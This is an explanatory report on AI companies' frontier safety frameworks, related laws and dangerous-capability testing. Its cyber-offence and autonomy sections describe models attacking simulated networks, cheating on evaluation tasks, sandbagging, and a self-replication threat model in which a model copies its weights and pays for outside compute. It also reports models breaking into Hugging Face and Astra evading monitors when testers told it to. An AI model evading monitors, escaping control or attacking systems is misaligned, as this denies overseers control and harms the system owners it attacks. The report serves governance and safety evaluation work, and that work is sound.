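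When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it had not decided what a Critical classification would require, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. It worked out much of this under pressure, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest isolation for work involving Astra, and from 7 August it monitored the model whenever it used tools. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. The company's largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

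Before releasing Astra, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of approved testers. The company judged that these measures reduced the risk enough to release the model.

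Some outsiders thought that OpenAI had recognised the Critical level too late. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, reported in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident might already have crossed it. But OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the incident and still describes Astra as the first model at that level. The disagreement depends partly on which condition is used. One break-in cannot show that a model can defeat many well-protected systems, but it might satisfy the second condition if the attack was new and Hugging Face counted as a well-protected target.

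A company can also apply the precautions for a threshold without concluding that a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this when it added filters to Claude Mythos Preview to block help with known weapons. It did something similar for AI research in February 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold in the policy then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

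Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro placed the model above the alert threshold for cybersecurity but below every critical level. OpenAI may classify a model as "High" because it could not rule out a capability, so the two companies' classifications are hard to compare.

### Disagreements over the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said it would manage the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for severe, measurable harms that would be either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects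 tend to build slowly and are hard to separate from other influences on people.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for not keeping persuasion in the framework even as a research subject. It accepts that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but says the company still has its own responsibility.

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a critical level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), based on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change a great deal.

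Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind expects manipulation to do its damage relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It gives these as reasons to avoid costly security measures, but it still wants to know whether a model can manipulate people, while OpenAI concludes that tests before release are the wrong tool. Google DeepMind's position seems stronger. A slow harm leaves more time to respond, but a company that has not measured this ability will have less idea of what to look for.

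OpenAI has since put manipulation back on one of its lists because of European rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, lists manipulation alongside cyber-offence, weapons and loss of control. But the framework sets no levels of manipulative ability, and OpenAI repeats its view there that monitoring after release is generally more suitable than testing beforehand.

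OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The need for material and equipment is a reason to expect less uplift from a model's advice. The secrecy is only a reason why a company cannot measure that uplift by itself, since its staff may be unable to tell whether an answer is dangerously accurate. Governments can help, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration has done by testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's framework includes nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's current thresholds mention only chemical and biological ones.

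The companies also disagree about how to handle deception and loss of control. Anthropic's threshold depends on a model's situation as well as its abilities. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and whose sabotage could thus make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model could therefore cross the threshold when a company gives it more access, even if its test scores stay the same.

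Google DeepMind's lower level for stealth and situational awareness, added in April 2026, applies when the company cannot rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches it, the company assesses the risk periodically and adds further safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance on tests, independent replication and the undermining of safeguards as research subjects. Its Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for them, so a worrying result does not automatically trigger any action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports, for example, that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI does set levels for loss of control in its legal document, but describes most of them as exploratory.

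The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's thresholds don't cover cyber-offence. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which shows that a company can be more careful than its framework requires, but much then depends on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

### When companies' own rules require tests

Google DeepMind requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It may skip this for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. An updated version needs a new assessment only if its abilities have grown meaningfully and the growth could undermine the company's earlier case for accepting the risk. Staff judge this partly by the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. Many updates can therefore be released without full dangerous-capability tests.

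OpenAI runs a set of standard evaluations before it deploys the models covered by its legal document. It may add lighter tests when it releases an update or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It can cover other models in its next general Risk Report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

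Anthropic used to set a timetable for tests. Its first policy called for a full assessment after at most three months of improvements to a model, and in 2024 the company extended this to six months. It had missed one deadline by three days and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Hurried tests can miss abilities, but results from less frequent tests can go out of date, since developers may release several models in six months.

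The rules for internal use are looser. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for outside releases, because it considers background checks and access limits enough for its own staff. It does review risky internal uses of models that have reached its levels for AI research or stealth. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Staff may already have been using the model for some time before that determination.

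OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but the models involved were being evaluated without them. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that takes place before the first internal use and can block it. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor Anthropic's requires a test before first internal use for every new model.

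METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine specify how often to evaluate, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover elicitation. Meta's framework includes all three, and xAI's includes none. A framework that does not mention elicitation can require tests on schedule and still allow tests too weak to bring out a model's full capabilities.

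### What the laws require

Lawmakers have built on the companies' frameworks, so the law largely requires developers to have a framework, follow it and report the results. The main European document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

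That chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber-offence
- harmful manipulation

It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not list manipulation. The law places its fullest duties on developers with more than $500 million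 in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train.

| Stage | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer completes a full risk assessment, including model evaluations | The developer follows its own published framework |
| Internal use | The developer runs lighter tests at suitable points during development | The developer sends the state summaries of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
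| After changes | The developer reassesses a model before releasing a change that undermines the earlier assessment | The developer publishes a new report with any substantially modified version |
| Reporting | The EU's AI Office receives the report by release, or up to 15 working days later if the developer supplies an interim report first | The public can read the report no later than the day of release |

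The Code has stricter testing requirements than California's law but weaker requirements for public disclosure. European signatories must do a full assessment before release. The detailed report goes to the AI Office, and signatories must publish a summary only where this would help to assess or reduce the risks. A Californian developer must publish its findings by the day of release. A large developer must also explain how it will assess dangerous capabilities, including before extensive internal use, but the law does not prescribe any particular test or pass mark.

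The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions. OpenAI lists three: the model's abilities have not materially changed, the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second exception allows a company that releases models quickly to skip updating the report on a model already in wide use because a successor is about to arrive.

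New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's in the risks it covers and when it requires reports. The timing differs mainly for safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California.

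California, New York and Europe do not make developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. In California and New York, a company can lawfully release a model without any specific dangerous-capability test, unless it has committed to one in its framework. In Europe, a signatory must complete its assessment before release, but it judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

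### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements, sometimes backed by pressure. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

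A framework for testing models' hacking ability followed in August. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the details of the government's testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the tests are, or what happens if a model does badly.

On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a further set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the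 standards.

Under these arrangements, a company can still release a model before testing is complete. A window of "up to" 30 days could be much shorter in practice, and the accord sets a deadline for hiring auditors but not for completing an audit. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models suggests that a company may face consequences for ignoring the government's concerns, but that threat is less predictable than a rule.

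### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in use at its competitors, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

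The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no other company scored above a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

Both assessments predate the 2026 revisions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and both reflect their authors' views of good practice. SaferAI's criteria, for example, reward numerical limits on risk. Anthropic moved away from detailed advance requirements because it found that specific tests and controls soon became outdated. That is a good reason to change the tests, but it does not explain why a company could not state how much risk it would accept.

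When the two organisations published earlier ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind told the Guardian that the ratings did not account for all of its safety work. The objection is reasonable, since a company may do more than it has written down, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But outsiders can hold a company only to its public commitments, and California's law likewise enforces the framework a developer has published.

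## Cyber offence

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyber-offence, and both the European Code and California's law cover it. The threat is that an AI model could find and exploit software flaws faster than people can now, or do so for people who lack the skill. An attacker must discover a flaw and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something its owner has not allowed. A model can be much better at discovering flaws than at developing exploits, or the reverse.

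According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI will probably let hostile actors pursue the same goals faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has argued that the main danger comes from old weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). If he is right, a model could do great harm by making familiar attacks easy enough to try on many more victims, even if it invented no new kind of attack.

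### From puzzles to networks

Cyber tests fall roughly into four levels of realism.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Staged puzzles | Find a weakness that testers planted in a small practice system | It has a specific skill, such as analysing a program without its source code |
| Known flaws | Build a working exploit from the description of a real flaw | It could help attack people who have not yet installed a repair |
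| Unknown flaws | Break into current software in which nobody has planted anything | It could give an attacker a method for which no repair exists |
| Simulated networks | Carry an attack through many steps and several machines | It can plan, combine skills and recover from failures without human help |

AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. Only eight of the 70 puzzles it uses for comparisons over time are at the top, expert level, so one puzzle can move a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

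Tests on known software flaws can be hard to score. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model receives descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and must crash the affected programs. A crash counts only if the repaired version of the program survives the same input. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make clear enough that the model must use the flaw described, so a model may lose points for finding a different one. In ExploitGym, a model must produce full exploits for 898 flaws. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of these flaws can be fully exploited, so a perfect model would score about 65%.

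The security company Irregular uses its FrontierCyber suite to test whether models can find unknown flaws, giving them objectives to achieve on real, current software and hardware. A model can solve some of the challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so a pass does not always mean that it has discovered a new one.

The simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges, are the most realistic tests in the length of the attack, but their targets are not always realistic. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, and its builders deliberately included a route to full control. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Models also start with access to the network, so a pass is little evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

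### How long a task models can complete

AISI combines its puzzle results into a time horizon, which is how long a task can be before a model's predicted success rate falls below 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Models get 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit deliberately set low to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

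In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the earlier estimate.

Two models released that spring, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark a new, faster trend, and its tasks are too short to measure how far ahead they are. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

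The trend seems fairly robust. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on general software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. But all three estimates come from the same basic method, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

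Results on the simulated networks have risen too. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the version AISI tested first, though chance alone could explain the difference. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site, in three of ten attempts. By the summer, according to The Decoder, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

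### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this "differential access". When Anthropic released the next models of this class in June, it still described them as capable enough to present significant risks.

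Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, treating the discovery of flaws separately from their exploitation.

Epoch AI combined the exploitation benchmarks into a single index and compared both models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked so similar. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Others used benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score.

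The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. The start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

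Mythos Preview's least impressive result came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most closely examined programs in the world. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. This result is weak evidence about software in general, because other AI tools had already searched curl and there may have been little left to find.

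Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. That advantage may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, since a model that can build an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real. This would still save defenders a lot of work. Settling the question would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

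Later results support treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July and found it better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Irregular compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while Sol solved 34. During the tests, Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

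| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty levels Irregular assigned in advance did not predict the models' results well. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Both models failed at the Elite level, which suggests a real limit, but it is unclear how far that limit lies above their current abilities.

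Astra also scored below the maximum on two of OpenAI's own tests. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but 39.0% on flaws disclosed in the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is about two-thirds of the highest score the benchmark's creators think possible, if OpenAI used the standard set-up. During the test on recent flaws, OpenAI found that Astra had discovered two previously unknown flaws and built them into an attack.

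One of the few available comparisons between companies uses Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular told Epoch AI that different companies' scores on this test are comparable. But Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, came out in the same week as Astra, and Anthropic reports that it equalled or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

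On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest simulated network so far, "Zero Energy". It built the network with advice from NCSC to represent a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one.

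GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solved the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that finished; an unrelated technical fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost per solution at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

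Twelve successes in a row are still consistent with a model that fails one time in five. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a streak is *p*^12, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 78%. A failure rate of one in five would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again.

Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its networks. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to place the models at the Critical level.

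A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. They still had no login details, but in effect they started as an attacker would after gaining a foothold. The next version will test separately whether a model can get in from outside and what it can do once inside. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. It tested them without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary user could do with the public product.

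### Do weakly defended networks overstate the danger?

The objection that practice networks are easier than real targets was strongest in April, when AISI's networks had no defensive tools and did not penalise a model for actions that would set off an alarm.

Zero Energy partly addresses the objection because it has automated security controls and experts reviewed its design. It still has no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so a model that solves it may be caught on a live network. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so a model has fewer ways in but also less to search through.

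Irregular's set of shorter challenges provides the best evidence that detection remains an obstacle. Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. It had improved a great deal at breaking in without getting much better at staying hidden. However, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen ran 18 American and Chinese models against a defended network, Claude Mythos was the only one to get to the end. The models had no supporting software, so the test may understate what an attacker with a good scaffold could do with them.

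Evaluators also disagree about how well Astra can attack the best-protected targets. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The set-up may explain part of the difference, because experts led OpenAI's assessments, while Irregular used its own suites of challenges. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

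The objection matters less for ordinary organisations, many of which are not well defended. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The tests on undefended networks may therefore be a fair guide to the risk for a small company that has neglected its updates, though they are little help in judging the risk to a well-guarded bank.

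### Attackers and defenders

The skills that help attackers find flaws also help defenders repair them, and defenders have used these skills on a large scale. Horne says that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. AISI used frontier models to check its own cloud systems for weaknesses and found several configuration errors. The results were most useful when people put more work into guiding the models.

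After defenders find a flaw, someone has to repair it without breaking the software, and users have to install the repair. The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on repairing flaws in real code. Its code worked 59.8% of the time, but was both working and secure only 19.0% of the time. Endor Labs sells security products, and Fable 5's filters may have lowered its score, so this is weak evidence about the underlying model. There is little other evidence. Only one of the benchmarks Epoch AI collected explicitly tests defence.

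Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because they have to avoid disrupting their own systems. He thinks attacks will probably grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

Restricting the best models gives defenders some time, but anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI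 warns that these results do not show whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

For several months, test scores rose without a rise in recorded attacks. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no matching increase in the exploitation of flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the vulnerabilities involved were new, and the tools gave attackers no ability they could not have obtained otherwise.

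These attacks fit NCSC's expectation that AI would first make familiar methods faster and cheaper. They do not show that criminals can do what Astra did on Zero Energy. NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. If a developer holds back its best model, attackers can still use open models, and their access to commercial models depends on how well companies check who is using their products.

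## Autonomy and the automation of AI research

The Astra models worked for hours without help to get through AISI's Zero Energy network. Developers use "autonomy" to cover this kind of persistence, a model's ability to acquire resources to run copies of itself, and its ability to do AI research. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, and each has its own threat model.

### Three abilities and the threats they pose

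A model that completes long tasks alone reduces a wrongdoer's need for skilled people. It also lets a criminal run as many frauds or intrusions at once as the computing budget allows, rather than the few they could manage if they had to check every step. Long tasks are harder for legitimate users to supervise, because someone who sees only the result of two days' work has fewer chances to notice that a model has gone wrong than someone who reviews each change.

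Self-replication is a threat because the developer might no longer be able to switch the model off. In the usual scenario, a model obtains its own weights, copies them to computers outside the developer's control and pays for those computers with money it has earned or stolen. It might do this against everyone's wishes, or because somebody told it to.

The worry about automating AI research is that AI progress would speed up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Safeguards and laws would have less time to adapt to each generation of models, and an evaluation that arrived three months late would miss far more than it does today. A company could create this threat without a criminal or a misbehaving model being involved, just by succeeding at what it is trying to do.

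### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of the first ability is METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that have clear instructions and results that software can check. It then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5, so a single slow worker has less influence on the result. Because these professionals are new to each task, a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish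 it much sooner.

Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it on every task six times. It looks for runs in which the model cheated, rescores them where necessary, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

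The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, set *p* to 0.8. Then (*t*/*h*)^*b* must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, which gives

*t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*b*)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours if its slope is 1, but only 1 hour if its slope is 0.5. At a slope of 1, its 99% horizon would be less than 10 minutes, so the 50% figure is very misleading for anyone who needs near-certain success. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

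The time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can keep working. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

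### The trend since 2025

METR's first paper on the method, published in March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, which it says expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

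The revision did not change the long-run trend, but it made recent progress look faster. The first row below uses the old estimates for the earliest models in both columns.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year, compared with about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. Much of the change between the old and new estimates came from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets do not measure quite the same thing.

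Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too low.

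METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially. Some of METR's new tasks are far longer than any in the earlier set, and others are more open-ended.

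Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments for METR. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That report is second-hand and other accounts differ, so it is better evidence that the models were generally weak at this task than that none of their designs was useful.

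The training method probably explains part of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when software can check the answer. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability, the three that showed one were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

The pace of improvement in judgement also depends on how researchers measure it. *TasteVal* (2026) compares models with human experts in "research taste", the skill of choosing and running worthwhile experiments. The models' recent doubling time is between 1.7 and 5.0 months when taste is measured as a multiplier on computing power, but about 14.6 months when it is measured as a multiplier on performance.

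### How far to trust the numbers

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Strong models fail few of the tasks, so a handful of results determine where the curve crosses 50%. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

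Human times are uncertain for shorter tasks too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 29% of the 228 tasks as having no valid human measurement, often because too few people succeeded. METR also leaves out failed attempts when it averages the times, which makes a task look easier than it was if, say, half the people who tried it gave up.

In a late November LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

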